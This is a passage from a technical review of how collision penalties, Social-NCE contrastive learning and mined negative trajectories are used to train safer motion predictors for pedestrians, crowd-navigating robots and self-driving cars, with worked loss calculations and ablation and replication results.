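The pedestrian in the earlier example passes a standing person at 80 centimetres, but the model predicts distances of 70, 55 and 70 centimetres at the three critical steps. If $D$ is 60 centimetres, the sum of the two body radii, only the middle step is penalised, by 0.05. If $D$ is 75 centimetres, the penalty is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.30. If the model overestimated the distances by the same amounts, there would be no penalty. A large $D$ gives earlier warning, but it also penalises correct predictions for friends who walk 70 centimetres apart.

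The gradient pushes each penalised position directly away from the neighbour. This bends the path if the neighbour is to one side, but if the neighbour is straight ahead, it pushes the position backwards, so the model learns to slow down rather than step aside.

Penalties for leaving the road work the same way. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Rahimi and Alahi, 2024) uses $\max(0, \varphi + m)$, where $\varphi$ is the distance to the edge of the drivable area, negative inside it, and $m$ is a safety margin. With a margin of half a metre, the penalty is 0.7 for a point 20 centimetres outside the road, 0.3 for one 20 centimetres inside, and zero for one a metre inside. Adding this loss to the Wayformer predictor reduced its off-road error from 2.73 to 1.58 on nuScenes and from 0.68 to 0.28 on Argoverse 2, with almost no change in displacement error. These tests were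 open-loop, and the off-road error is essentially what the new loss minimises.

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of a bad path instead of moving the path. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to the recorded path, 0.1 to a legal turn and 0.1 to a path across the pavement. The likelihood loss depends only on the 0.8, so it would be the same if the pavement path had 0.2 and the turn had 0. With a fixed list of options, an unlikelihood term adds $-\log(1-p)$ for a forbidden option with probability $p$, which is 0.11 in the first case and 0.22 in the second. This formula can't be applied directly to continuous positions, because the model then outputs densities, which can exceed 1. *Motion Forecasting with Unlikelihood Training in Continuous Space* (Zhu, Zahran and colleagues, 2022) develops an objective for continuous positions that lowers the probability of predicted trajectories that conflict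 with the map or other context. On nuScenes and Argoverse, it avoided up to 56% of such violations and improved accuracy by up to 9%. Both figures are best cases from forecasting datasets, so they don't show how the models would perform in closed loop.

### When the penalty disappears

Liu and colleagues object that penalties on predicted collisions become "utterly ineffective" once the model fits its training data well. For predictions made from recorded states, this follows directly from the formula. Suppose the recorded agent keeps a distance of at least $D + m$ from a neighbour, and the prediction is within $e$ of the recorded position. Then

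$$\lVert \hat{s}_t - s^{\,j}_t\rVert \;\ge\; D + m - e$$

If $e$ is smaller than $m$, the hinge and its gradient are both zero. With a recorded gap of 80 centimetres and a $D$ of 60 centimetres, $m$ is 20 centimetres. A model with 5-centimetre errors therefore learns nothing from the penalty, however badly it would behave 30 centimetres from a stranger. Bansal and colleagues had already made this point about their own collision loss, which they expected to work only early in training unless the data contained collisions.

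The result changes when the same model runs on its own output. If its 5-centimetre errors are all towards the neighbour, its predicted position is 25 centimetres off course after five steps, and the gap has shrunk to 55 centimetres. The penalty is 0.05 at the fifth step and 0.10 at the sixth, although the model's error on recorded inputs hasn't changed.

Perturbed states have a similar effect. If the developer shifts the walker 30 centimetres towards the neighbour, the gap shrinks to 50 centimetres. A model that corrects a fifth of the offset per step predicts a first position 56 centimetres away, which incurs a penalty of 0.04, so training pushes the model to return faster. Bansal and colleagues kept perturbed paths that hit other agents or left the road so that their penalties would stay active throughout training.

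The penalty may eventually reach zero on rollouts too, which is the aim, because the model then no longer comes too close in the states it reaches. It is a warning sign if the penalty is zero on recorded inputs while rollouts still collide. Developers can spot this by logging how many training examples have a nonzero penalty, separately for recorded, perturbed and rolled-out inputs.

Many predictors don't fit their data closely enough for the objection to apply in full. In the tests by Liu and colleagues on ETH and UCY, the best of 20 predicted endpoints was off by between 0.18 and 1.22 metres on average, depending on the model and the location. Errors are usually smaller on training data. But a person's past movement doesn't determine where they will be in 4.8 seconds, so a model that hasn't memorised the recordings will often be off by more than 20 centimetres.

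Models with several candidate paths are another exception. Under winner-takes-all training, the imitation loss corrects only the path closest to the recording, so the others can still leave the road late in training. Rahimi and Alahi therefore apply their penalty to all six of their model's paths. *Diverse Probabilistic Trajectory Forecasting with Admissibility Constraints* (2023) raises the same objection to models that only maximise likelihood, and combines its off-road penalty with a mechanism that spreads out the predictions. *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge* (2020) uses a fixed list of candidate paths and lowers the score of every candidate that leaves the road. This penalty still applies after the model fits the recorded path, because the off-road candidates stay on the list. However, all three methods start from recorded scenes, so they don't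 train the model on what to do after it has drifted.

### What the ablations found

Bansal and colleagues tested their additions one at a time in closed-loop simulation. Every model was trained on about 60 days of driving, with the car's past positions hidden in half the examples so that the model couldn't simply copy the car's earlier motion. In one test, the car had to get round a parked vehicle, starting at five speeds in each of four places, for 20 variations. In another, it started off-centre and at an angle before a bend, also in 20 variations.

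| Model | Training | Hit the parked car | Recovered before the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Behaviour cloning | about half | none |
| M1 | M0 plus perturbed paths | about half | the slower half |
| M2 | M1 plus penalties and related losses | about half | the slower half |
| M3 | M2 with half the weight on imitation | about half | all |
| M4 | M2 with imitation switched off at random for half the examples | 10% | all |

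Perturbed paths clearly helped the car return to its lane, but it still hit the parked vehicle, even when the penalties were added with the imitation loss at full weight. One likely reason is that some perturbed paths lead into other agents, so the imitation loss pulls the prediction towards a collision while the penalty pushes it away. Suppose such a path passes 40 centimetres from a neighbour, $D$ is 60 centimetres and $\lambda$ is 0.2. With squared error at full weight, the total loss is lowest at 50 centimetres, which is still a collision. Halving the imitation weight moves the minimum to 60 centimetres.

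This doesn't explain why M4 did so much better than M3. Switching off the imitation loss at random for half the examples gives the same total loss on average as halving its weight, so the difference must come from how the randomness affected training, or from chance. The 20 parked-car scenarios also came from only four places. M3 did better than M4 in a third test, behind a slow car, where M4 twice tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road.

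The experiment also lacks a model trained with penalties but no perturbed paths, which would test the objection most directly. M2 added several losses at once, including some for extra tasks such as predicting where other vehicles would go, so the results don't isolate the effect of the collision penalty. Yadav and Meisen (2026) argue in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that relying on such hand-made losses can produce brittle models, but they don't test this.

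Gao and colleagues' work on *Lao Siji* provides more direct evidence. Their clearance loss is the hinge $\max(0, 0.3 - d)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres between the car's planned outline and a road edge or another agent. They applied it to states the model had reached in its own rollouts. In an earlier version with no teacher to supply corrected paths, adding these states with only the penalties raised the score by 0.111, with an interval from 0.070 to 0.154. Keeping these states but switching off the loss removed most of the gain. A penalty can therefore still improve a model that has already learned from recordings, provided it applies to the states the model reaches.

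When a teacher supplied corrected paths for some states, removing the clearance loss from the unlabelled states worsened the result by only 0.007, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But the labelled samples kept their own clearance penalty, so this doesn't show that penalties are redundant once a model has labelled recoveries.

Gao and colleagues let the penalty's gradient move the planned path only sideways, so that the model couldn't reduce the loss by slowing down. The penalty therefore didn't improve braking, and at-fault front collisions stayed between 12 and 18 of the 433 scenes in every training variant. For braking, the car relied on openpilot's existing estimate of the vehicle ahead and a hand-written speed rule. Without that rule, these collisions rose from 15 to 76.

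## Contrastive training with synthetic collisions

A penalty on predicted collisions applies only when the model predicts a position too close to somebody, so it fades as the model learns to fit its recorded inputs. Liu and colleagues avoid this with Social-NCE, a method that picks points right beside other people and trains the model to tell them apart from the place where the agent really went. These points stay in the training data however accurate the model becomes. Social-NCE can therefore create negative examples from safe recordings, and Liu and colleagues attribute closed-loop collisions to the lack of such examples.

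### Learning by comparison

Social-NCE is self-supervised, meaning that a program derives the training labels from the data itself, without anyone having to label or stage collisions. Because a recording contains everyone's later positions, the program can look up where an agent was 1.6 seconds later and where other people were at that moment.

The method adapts InfoNCE, a contrastive loss popular in research on images and language. Training with InfoNCE is like answering multiple-choice questions. The model turns the situation it observes into a list of numbers $q$, called the query, and turns each possible answer into a list of the same length, called a key. The key $k_0$ belongs to the correct answer, and $k_1$ to $k_N$ belong to wrong ones, which serve as negative examples. The loss is

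$$L_{\text{NCE}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(q,k_0)/\tau)}{\sum_{n=0}^{N}\exp(\text{sim}(q,k_n)/\tau)}$$

The cosine similarity, sim, is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the developer sets in advance. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct key based on similarity, so the loss is small when the query is much closer to the correct key than to the others. If there are 16 wrong keys and all 17 keys are equally similar to the query, the probability is 1/17 and the loss is log 17, or 2.83.

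In Social-NCE, a small network $\psi$ produces the query by turning the motion predictor's encoding $h^i_t$ of the scene up to step $t$ into eight numbers. The possible answers are positions, and a second small network $\phi$ turns each position, together with a number of steps $\delta t$, into eight numbers as well. The model therefore has to identify which of several positions the agent will occupy in $\delta t$ steps, using only the past.

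### Eight points around each neighbour

The correct answer is the agent's recorded position at step $t+\delta t$. The wrong answers lie on a ring around every other agent's recorded position at the same step:

$$s^{-} = s^{\,j}_{t+\delta t} + \rho\,(\cos\theta_p,\ \sin\theta_p) + \varepsilon, \qquad \theta_p = 0^\circ, 45^\circ, \dots, 315^\circ$$

Here $s^{\,j}_{t+\delta t}$ is the future position of neighbour $j$, $\rho$ is the radius of the ring, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise of about 5 centimetres. The correct position gets the same kind of noise, which keeps the networks from memorising exact coordinates. A scene with $M$ agents yields $8(M-1)$ negatives.

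Liu and colleagues match the radius to the size of the agents, using 0.2 metres for pedestrian forecasting and 0.6 metres for the robot. Two people whose centres are 0.2 metres apart would overlap, so the forecasting negatives are clearly collisions. The robot's negatives are less clearly so. If the expert robot passes a pedestrian at 0.65 metres, one of the eight negative points may lie only 0.05 metres from the correct answer, and the noise can place it farther from the pedestrian than the correct answer is.

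As an example of the loss, take a scene with three agents and a single horizon. The two neighbours give 16 negatives. The temperature is 0.1, and the query's similarity to the correct key is 0.8. If its similarity to every negative is 0.5, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+16\,e^{5}} = \log\!\big(1+16\,e^{-3}\big) \approx 0.59$$

If training lowers the negatives' similarity to 0.2, the exponent becomes −6 and the loss falls to 0.04. With a temperature of 1, the same improvement would lower the loss only from 2.55 to 2.28.

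A low temperature also concentrates training on the negatives that are hardest to reject. Suppose one of the 16 negatives has a similarity of 0.7 and the other 15 have 0.2. The hard one accounts for 91% of the total push away from negatives at a temperature of 0.1, but only 10% at a temperature of 1.

By default, Liu and colleagues combine horizons of one, two, three and four steps. For each horizon, the denominator in their published formula contains the keys for all four, including the correct keys for the other three. If a developer implements the formula as written, the average loss stays above log 4, or about 1.39, and can't approach zero.

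The full training loss adds the contrastive term to the usual one:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(f, g) + \lambda\, L_{\text{SocialNCE}}(f, \psi, \phi)$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $g$ is the decoder and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the contrastive term. The developer can discard $\psi$ and $\phi$ after training, so predictions take no longer than before.

The encoder receives only past positions, but the negatives surround the neighbours' future positions. Rejecting the negatives reliably therefore requires the encoder's summary to contain information about where the neighbours are going. The decoder can then use this information to keep clear of the neighbours.

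Minimising the InfoNCE loss maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the input and its representation, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This bound assumes that the negatives are drawn at random from the same distribution as the correct answers. Social-NCE deliberately picks its negatives from elsewhere, so the case for it rests on experiments rather than on this bound.

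### Fewer collisions in pedestrian forecasts

Liu and colleagues first added the loss to two published predictors, Social-STGCNN and Trajectron++, without changing their architectures. They trained each model on four of the five ETH and UCY recordings and tested it on the fifth. The table gives the collision rates in per cent.

| Test recording | Social-STGCNN | With Social-NCE | Trajectron++ | With Social-NCE |
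|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 1.33 | 0.61 | 1.16 | 0.00 |
| Hotel | 3.82 | 3.35 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Univ | 9.11 | 6.44 | 3.38 | 3.08 |
| Zara1 | 2.27 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Zara2 | 6.86 | 3.37 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Average | 4.70 | 2.96 | 1.37 | 0.93 |

The collision rate fell in all ten comparisons, and accuracy hardly changed. The average error of the best of 20 predicted endpoints fell from 0.765 to 0.756 metres for Social-STGCNN and from 0.403 to 0.398 metres for Trajectron++.

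The reported average reductions in collision rate, 37.0% for Social-STGCNN and 45.7% for Trajectron++, are calculated differently. The 37.0% compares the average collision rates, 4.70% and 2.96%. The 45.7% is the average of five separate reductions, including 100% on ETH, where the rate fell from 1.16% to zero, and less than 10% on Univ and Zara2. Comparing the average rates for Trajectron++, 1.37% and 0.93%, gives a reduction of 32%, while averaging the separate reductions for Social-STGCNN gives 40%. Social-STGCNN therefore appears to benefit more by the first method, and Trajectron++ by the second.

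These rates also cover only the first four predicted steps, or 1.6 seconds, because both models predict each agent independently, using neighbours' positions that soon go out of date. This limit is reasonable for comparing two ways of training the same model, but it excludes the last two thirds of the forecast, where errors have had the most time to build up. The training negatives also came from one to four steps ahead, so the test covers only the period that the new loss addresses.

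A second test avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues used scenes from the TrajNet++ pedestrian benchmark in which people interact. They tested two recurrent models that predict everyone's motion jointly, and counted collisions over all 12 steps. Contrastive training reduced the collision rate from 6.44% to 5.31% for Social-LSTM and from 5.49% to 4.59% for Directional-LSTM, or by about 17% in each case. In scenes where the pedestrian has to avoid oncoming people, the rate fell from 13.1% to 10.8% for Social-LSTM and from 12.9% to 10.4% for Directional-LSTM. The endpoint errors were the same to two decimal places.

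The TrajNet++ results are more informative about feedback, because each predicted step becomes input to the next for everyone in the scene. The reductions are about half as large as on ETH and UCY, although different models and scenes could explain some of the difference. More than one in ten of the avoidance cases still ended in a collision.

### The robot in the crowd

The effect was largest for the robot that crosses a simulated crowd. Liu and colleagues used behavioural cloning on the same 5,000 expert episodes to train three policies, one with the imitation loss alone, one with an added contrastive loss whose negatives were random points, and one with Social-NCE at a contrastive weight of $\lambda = 0.1$.

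| Training | Collisions | Time to goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 11.1% ± 1.5 | 10.31 s | 0.28 |
| Cloning with random negatives | 18.6% ± 4.7 | 10.32 s | 0.24 |
| Cloning with Social-NCE | 3.4% ± 1.4 | 10.33 s | 0.32 |

Social-NCE reduced the collision rate from 11.1% to 3.4%, a drop of about 69%. The robot reached its goal as quickly as before, so the improvement didn't come from driving more slowly. Each figure is an average over the last ten models saved during training, five epochs (passes through the data) apart. Such models resemble each other, so the spread between them probably understates how much independent training runs would differ. Even so, the drop in the collision rate is several times the reported spread.

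Social-NCE also reduced the amount of data needed. A robot trained by cloning alone on 2,000 demonstrations collided in 29% of tests. With Social-NCE, a robot trained on 2,000 demonstrations did about as well as one trained by cloning alone on 5,000. With 5,000 demonstrations, the Social-NCE robot earned more reward than the cloning-only robot did with 10,000.

The lack of negative examples can explain only some of the robot's collisions. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 2,000 to 5,000 cut the collision rate of plain cloning from 29% to 11%, even though the extra episodes came from the same careful expert. Many of the collisions must therefore have come from imitating the expert poorly in ordinary situations, a problem that more safe data reduced.

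Liu and colleagues also varied how far ahead the negatives lay. Negatives one step ahead didn't help at all, with collisions in 11.2% of tests. The rate was 9.1% with negatives two steps ahead, 5.8% with three, 6.1% with four, and 3.4% with all four horizons together. They attribute the failure at one step to short-sightedness. A robot can't move far in one step, so most points beside a pedestrian are out of reach and easy to reject. To reject points three steps ahead, the model has to anticipate where the pedestrian will be. The combined version also trains on four times as many points, which may account for some of its advantage.

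### How random negatives can do harm

In many applications of contrastive learning, developers use random examples as negatives. For the robot, this worked worse than no contrastive loss. One reason is that most random points are far from anybody. Suppose a developer draws 16 points from a square of 10 by 10 metres that contains two neighbours. A circle with a radius of 60 centimetres around each neighbour covers 1.1 square metres, so on average only 0.4 of the 16 points fall inside either circle. The model can reject nearly all the others by predicting roughly where the agent is heading, which the imitation loss already teaches.

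Random negatives might also do harm. Liu and colleagues point out that some of them are places where the agent could safely have gone. In the pillar example, when the recorded walker goes left, a random point to the right of the pillar counts as a wrong answer, and training penalises the model for rating it as likely. A plausible point also tends to be similar to the query. If it is the one point with a similarity of 0.7 in the earlier numerical example, it accounts for 91% of the push, so the loss mainly teaches the model to rule out a safe future.

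*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a 2025 survey, describes the same problem in contrastive learning generally. It warns that "false negatives", examples that training wrongly treats as different from the correct one, make the learned representation inconsistent.

This explanation is less certain for the robot's 18.6%, because the robot's expert was a program, which probably leaves fewer alternatives open than a crowd of people does. Random negatives also did no consistent harm in the reinforcement learning tests below.

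Social-NCE's negatives can be wrong too, because a neighbour's recorded position depends on what the agent did. Suppose two people walk towards each other and both keep to the right. If one had kept to the left, the other would probably have done the same, leaving the space on that side free. The sampling rule still marks that space as a collision, because the recording shows somebody there. This matters little over a few steps, when people can't move far from their recorded paths, but it would cause more errors at longer horizons.

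### Help for reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues also added the contrastive loss to Rainbow, a reinforcement learning method that learns how much reward to expect from each action. The robot now learned by trial and error, earning reward for progress towards its goal and losing 1 point for a collision. It needed more than 4,000 episodes to reach a reward of 0.6 without the contrastive loss, and fewer than 2,000 with it. The loss raised the final reward only slightly. These results are averages over eight training runs.

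In offline reinforcement learning, the robot learns from a fixed set of logged episodes and can't try anything new. Liu and colleagues logged 30,000 episodes from a Rainbow robot at various stages of its training, then trained new robots on all or part of them. The table gives the new robots' average scores over ten runs, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an optimal robot scores 100.

| Share of the logged data | 100% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
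|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow alone | 80.1 | 75.2 | 53.2 | 14.4 |
| With random negatives | 81.3 | 71.5 | 51.7 | 7.0 |
| With Social-NCE | 91.6 | 84.6 | 79.2 | 69.0 |

With a quarter of the data, Social-NCE nearly matched the performance of Rainbow alone on the full dataset. But these results don't show that the problem was a lack of negative examples. A robot that learns by trial and error collides many times before it improves, and the logs include episodes from early in its training, so the data almost certainly already contained collisions, each with a low reward. A more likely explanation is that the contrastive loss trains the encoder from the start to pick out the features of the scene that matter, so the robot needs fewer crashes to learn them. The same effect may have contributed to the gains in imitation learning.

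### What the replication confirmed

Four students at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur repeated much of this work and described it in *[Re] Reproducibility Report* (Sen, Sinha and colleagues, 2022). They trained the models from scratch with the original code, then ported it to another software framework and trained them again. They ran out of time for the two TrajNet++ models.

| Collision rate with Social-NCE | Original paper | Original code, rerun | Code moved to new framework |
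|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 2.96% | 3.02% | 3.05% |
| Trajectron++ | 0.93% | 0.95% | 0.88% |
| Robot, imitation learning | 3.40% | 3.36% | 3.45% |

In the accompanying slides, *[Re] Contrastive Learning of Socially-aware Motion Representations*, Sen, Sinha and colleagues report that Social-NCE reduced collisions by 35.7% for Social-STGCNN, 34.8% for Trajectron++ and 68.9% for the robot. The written report gives 35.1% and 35.7% for the two forecasting models.

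The replication is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. Its tables contain no new runs without Social-NCE, and the reductions for Social-STGCNN and the robot compare the new runs with the original paper's baselines. If those baselines were unusually bad, the replication would not have revealed it. Both sets of runs also used the original paper's code, so an error in that code could affect both. The replication does show that the published code reliably produces the published results for Social-NCE, and that those results hold in a different software framework.

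When Sen and colleagues searched for better settings for Social-STGCNN, the best they found had a contrastive weight of 16 instead of 2 and negatives only one step ahead instead of up to four. These settings only lowered the collision rate from 3.54% to 3.45%. That difference is too small to show which horizon is better, so it doesn't clearly contradict the robot experiment, in which negatives one step ahead didn't help. It also suggests that the method doesn't depend on finely tuned settings, at least for this model.

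### A loss that doesn't reach the decoder

The contrastive term depends on the encoder $f$ and the two small networks, but not on the decoder $g$. Even if the encoder separated safe places from collisions perfectly, replacing the decoder with one that steers towards the nearest person would leave the contrastive loss unchanged. The imitation loss would rise, but it covers only recorded situations. Only the imitation loss trains the decoder to use the encoder's information about collisions.

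Liu and colleagues intended this separation because putting negative examples into the main loss can bias the model's output, and they wanted to improve the representation without that bias. The separation could explain why their forecasts stayed as accurate as before.

Every query also comes from a recorded history, in which the agent keeps a safe distance. Social-NCE should therefore help a robot avoid getting too close, but like other negative examples without a corrected path, its negatives don't teach the robot how to recover once it has done so. The robot did spend much less time at close range, but either avoidance or quicker recovery could explain that. Starting the trained robot right beside a pedestrian would help distinguish the two explanations.

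*ECAM* (Rosin, Rahman and Vascon, 2025), a later method for static obstacles, provides the clearest evidence about the decoder. It combines a contrastive loss modelled on Social-NCE with an explicit collision loss. It samples ten points on the outlines of walls and other obstacles, and places negatives half a metre from each point in eight directions. The collision loss acts directly on the decoder's output by penalising the squared distance between the recorded path and each candidate path that hits an obstacle.

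Each part was tested separately on SingularTrajectory, a predictor that outputs several candidate paths, using the ETH and UCY pedestrian datasets. The original model's paths hit an obstacle in 8.36% of cases, and giving it better access to the map lowered this to 8.19%. Adding only the contrastive loss to this version lowered the rate to 7.38%, adding only the collision loss lowered it to 5.46%, and adding both lowered it to 4.09%. The contrastive loss thus reduced the rate more with the collision loss (1.37 percentage points) than without it (0.81).

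Rosin and colleagues attribute this to the winner-takes-all rule in the main loss, which corrects only one candidate, usually one that is already clear of obstacles. The encoder learns where the obstacles are, but the main loss doesn't train the candidates that hit them to use that information. A robot that outputs one action at a time has no uncorrected candidates, which may be one reason a contrastive loss alone worked so much better in the crowd simulation.

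The combined method reduced obstacle collisions by 43% to 53% on three different predictors. The best candidate's average error rose by 1 to 2 centimetres and its endpoint error by 3 to 4 centimetres. Rosin and colleagues suspect that the collision loss makes the candidates less varied because it pulls every colliding path towards the one recorded path. They tested only forecasts from recorded scenes, so they didn't measure what happens after a model has drifted.

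### From collisions to rare cases

*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that shares two authors with Social-NCE, trains a predictor to represent how much each neighbour affects an agent's path. Its method is also contrastive but doesn't use collisions. It uses a crowd simulator, which can rerun a scene with one person removed. Training pulls the representations of the two scenes together if the agent's path stays the same and pushes them apart if it changes.

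A contrastive loss handles this with a yes-or-no label for each neighbour, so it pushes the representation equally far for someone who shifts the agent's path by 20 centimetres and someone who shifts it by a metre. Rahimi and colleagues also tried a ranking loss, which requires a larger distance for the neighbour with the larger effect:

$$L_{\text{ranking}} = \max(0,\ d_i - d_j + m)$$

Here neighbour $i$ has a smaller effect than neighbour $j$, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the distances between the representations with and without each of them, and $m$ is a margin. The ranking loss did better on recordings of basketball players, where the average displacement error was 0.562 metres for the original predictor, 0.550 with the contrastive loss and 0.544 with the ranking loss. Social-NCE's negatives are also all-or-nothing, since a point either lies on a ring around somebody or isn't in the set. A graded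 version might help there too, but Rahimi and colleagues measured displacement and the error in estimated effects, not collisions.

Contrastive learning remained common in motion prediction in 2025 and 2026, mostly for other purposes. The 2025 survey calls it a dominant technique for self-supervised learning, citing examples such as SmartPretrain, which combines a contrastive loss with other training tasks. *CARE* (2026) uses it to prepare an encoder for predicting whether an agent will go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. For each trajectory, the positive example is a copy with some steps hidden, and the negative is a corrupted copy.

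Much recent work aims at rare situations. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) defines these by how badly an existing predictor does, how close the agents come to colliding, and how abruptly the agent moves. Like Liu and colleagues, Rao and colleagues object to random negatives, but because most of them show ordinary driving and are easy to tell apart from a rare manoeuvre, so they dominate the training while adding little to what the model learns. Rao and colleagues instead select the negatives most similar to the query and give the closest ones the most weight. On nuScenes and on ETH and UCY, they report up to 28.8% lower prediction error than earlier methods on the hardest 1% of cases.

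Their negatives are other recorded trajectories, not collisions. A model trained this way may get better at recognising that a car is about to swerve, but it receives no examples of where the car must not go. Hard negatives of this sort are also the most likely to be mislabelled, since a trajectory that closely resembles the query may show the same manoeuvre. The method partly addresses this in a later training stage, where it groups similar trajectories and uses only those from other groups as negatives.

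Some of the newest pedestrian forecasting models are evaluated with Liu and colleagues' collision measure but not trained with their loss. The October 2026 paper *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* reports the measure but trains its model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how close a predicted path is to the recording and to the forecasts of five older predictors. The reward contains no collision term and the method uses no negative examples, yet collisions fell by 17%, from 2.54% to 2.11%. The share of predicted pedestrians with somebody within 45 centimetres also fell, from 25.7% to 23.4%, close to the 22.5% in the recordings. More accurate imitation can therefore remove some collisions, as the robot's results with more demonstrations also suggested.

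Robot researchers have also applied contrastive losses to whole trajectories. *OSIL* (2026) learns from a fixed dataset in which some trajectories are labelled "non-preferred", and infers from them what counts as unsafe. Compared with training without it, the contrastive loss helped the robots learn safer behaviour in every task tested except one with a simulated swimmer, without lowering their overall reward.

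Real collision data can also make a model worse if training doesn't separate it from the good examples. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) trained robots on 200,000 recorded movements, a tenth of them from collisions. Mixing the collisions with the successes gave the lowest success rate and the highest collision rate of the methods compared. A version that handled the two separately had the highest success rate and reduced collisions in every test environment.

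## Unsafe trajectories close to the demonstrated one

Social-NCE's negatives are single points beside other people, and its loss doesn't train the part of the network that outputs the path. Several driving methods from 2025 and 2026 use whole trajectories as negatives instead. They look for hard negatives, meaning paths that closely resemble the expert's but fail a safety check. Most apply these directly to the model's output.

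*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human driver who brakes hard behind another car. A predicted path ahead of the human's may cause a rear-end collision, while one the same distance behind is usually safe, but both have the same squared error.

Designers of such a method have to decide where the candidate paths come from, how to judge them unsafe, how close they should be to the expert's path, and which loss should use them. NegWAM (Zhang et al., November 2026) illustrates these choices well. It further trains a world-action model, a network that predicts both future camera images and the car's own path.

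### Choosing the negatives

The most obvious source of bad paths is the model itself, but it may produce too little variety. When Zhang and colleagues drew eight paths from their model for the same scene, the paths were only 2 centimetres apart on average. They therefore took their candidates from an existing list of about 16,000 trajectories, each 4 seconds long, and mined it as follows:

1. For each training scene, keep every trajectory whose average displacement error (ADE) from the expert's path is below 1 metre.
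2. Simulate each of these in the scene, with the other vehicles repeating their recorded paths, and keep those with an EPDMS of zero.
3. Whenever training reaches the scene, discard the paths closer than 0.3 metres to the expert's and draw up to 16 of the rest at random.

An EPDMS of zero normally means a serious violation, such as an at-fault collision with another vehicle or leaving the drivable area. The search found at least one usable negative for 85.8% of the training samples. Half of the negatives were more than 0.80 metres from the expert's path, and about 9% were closer than half a metre. The lower limit on distance excludes paths so similar to the expert's that a model could hardly avoid them without also avoiding the expert's path.

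In *Beyond Imitation*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to generate the negatives. Their method, BeyondDrive, produces unsafe paths near the expert's and uses a sampling rule to cover different kinds of failure. *ReWorld* follows the same approach, generating 64 candidates for each scene and keeping only the one closest to the expert's path among those that score below 0.6. It argues that a model can often reject a randomly chosen bad path from its shape alone, without learning anything about safety.

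The score in that rule is PDMS, from the first version of NAVSIM. It multiplies the penalties for collisions and leaving the road by an average of progress, time to collision and comfort, weighted 5, 5 and 2. A path that makes no progress but is otherwise perfect scores 7/12, or 0.58. An overly cautious path can therefore count as a negative under a threshold of 0.6, although this rarely matters if a more dangerous candidate is closer to the expert's path. Requiring a score of zero avoids this problem, but then some risky paths don't count as negatives. For example, a path that makes 80% of the possible progress and fails only the time-to-collision check has a PDMS of 0.5, so *ReWorld* would count it as a negative. NegWAM would not, because the path's EPDMS is 0.625 if it passes every other check.

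### Pushing predictions away

NegWAM generates paths by flow matching. During training, software mixes the expert's path with random noise, and the model learns how to get from the mixture back to the path. Zhang and colleagues apply a repulsion loss to the path that the model recovers. Let $a$ be the ADE between a negative and the expert's path, and $d$ the ADE between the same negative and the recovered path. The loss is

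$$\ell_{\text{rep}} = \max(0,\; 0.9\,a - d)$$

For a negative 0.80 metres from the expert's path, the loss is above zero whenever the distance $d$ between the recovered path and the negative is less than 0.72 metres. If $d$ is 0.50 metres, the loss is 0.22. If the model recovers the expert's path exactly, $d$ is 0.80 metres and the loss is zero. Training averages the loss over the scene's negatives and multiplies it by $1-t$, where $t$ is the share of noise in the mixture, because the model's estimate is less reliable with more noise.

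The margin depends on $a$ because no fixed margin suits every negative. With a margin of 0.3 metres, the loss would be zero for a prediction 0.5 metres from a negative, even if it was well off the expert's path. With a margin of 0.8 metres, a negative 0.4 metres from the expert's path would give a loss of 0.4 even for a perfect prediction, pushing the model away from the right answer.

The repulsion fades as the model gets more accurate, much like the collision penalties that Liu and colleagues criticised. If the recovered path is within $e$ of the expert's, it is at least $a - e$ from the negative, so the loss is zero once $e$ is below $0.1\,a$. For a typical negative, this means an average error below 8 centimetres over 4 seconds. Few driving models are that accurate, so the loss should stay above zero for many scenes.

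*ReWorld* uses a simpler repulsion loss, which is minus the average difference between the predicted path and the negative, multiplied by a weight of 0.04. It compares the movements from step to step, not the positions. This loss never switches off, so it always pulls the model a little beyond the expert's path. The effect is easy to see with a single number. Suppose the expert is at 0, the negative is at $-a$, the prediction is $x$, and the imitation loss is squared error. For any $x$ above $-a$, training minimises

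$$x^2 - \lambda\,(x + a)$$

which is smallest at $x = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.04$, the prediction ends up 0.02 units on the far side of the expert from the negative. With $\lambda = 1$, it would end up half a unit away. *ReWorld* likewise reports that too much repulsion competes with imitation and lowers the driving score.

A repulsion loss can also make training unstable. *CARF* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from successful and failed demonstrations, points out that if the loss simply subtracts the error on failures, training can lower it without limit by increasing that error. CARF's loss pushes the model away from a failure only until the error there exceeds a reference error taken from successes. The method also discards segments of failed demonstrations that its scoring network can't clearly classify, since a robot may do most of a task correctly before it fails.

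### Ranking paths against the scene

NegWAM also uses its negatives in a ranking loss. During training, the network receives the expert's path and each negative as extra inputs, together with the current camera image, and a small added network scores each path. An InfoNCE loss with a temperature of 0.1 then pushes the expert's score above those of the negatives. With 16 negatives, the loss is 1.93 if they all score 0.1 below the expert's path and 0.10 if they all score 0.5 below it.

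The extra inputs can draw on the camera image, but the ordinary planning computation can't draw on the extra inputs, so the developer can remove them after training. Planning then takes almost exactly as long as before. The benefit has to come through the layers that both computations share. Zhang and colleagues scored three paths in each of three scenes from different places. Each path scored highest in its own scene and negative in the other two. This shows that the scores depend on the scene, but matching paths to scenes is much easier than telling a safe path from an unsafe one 80 centimetres away.

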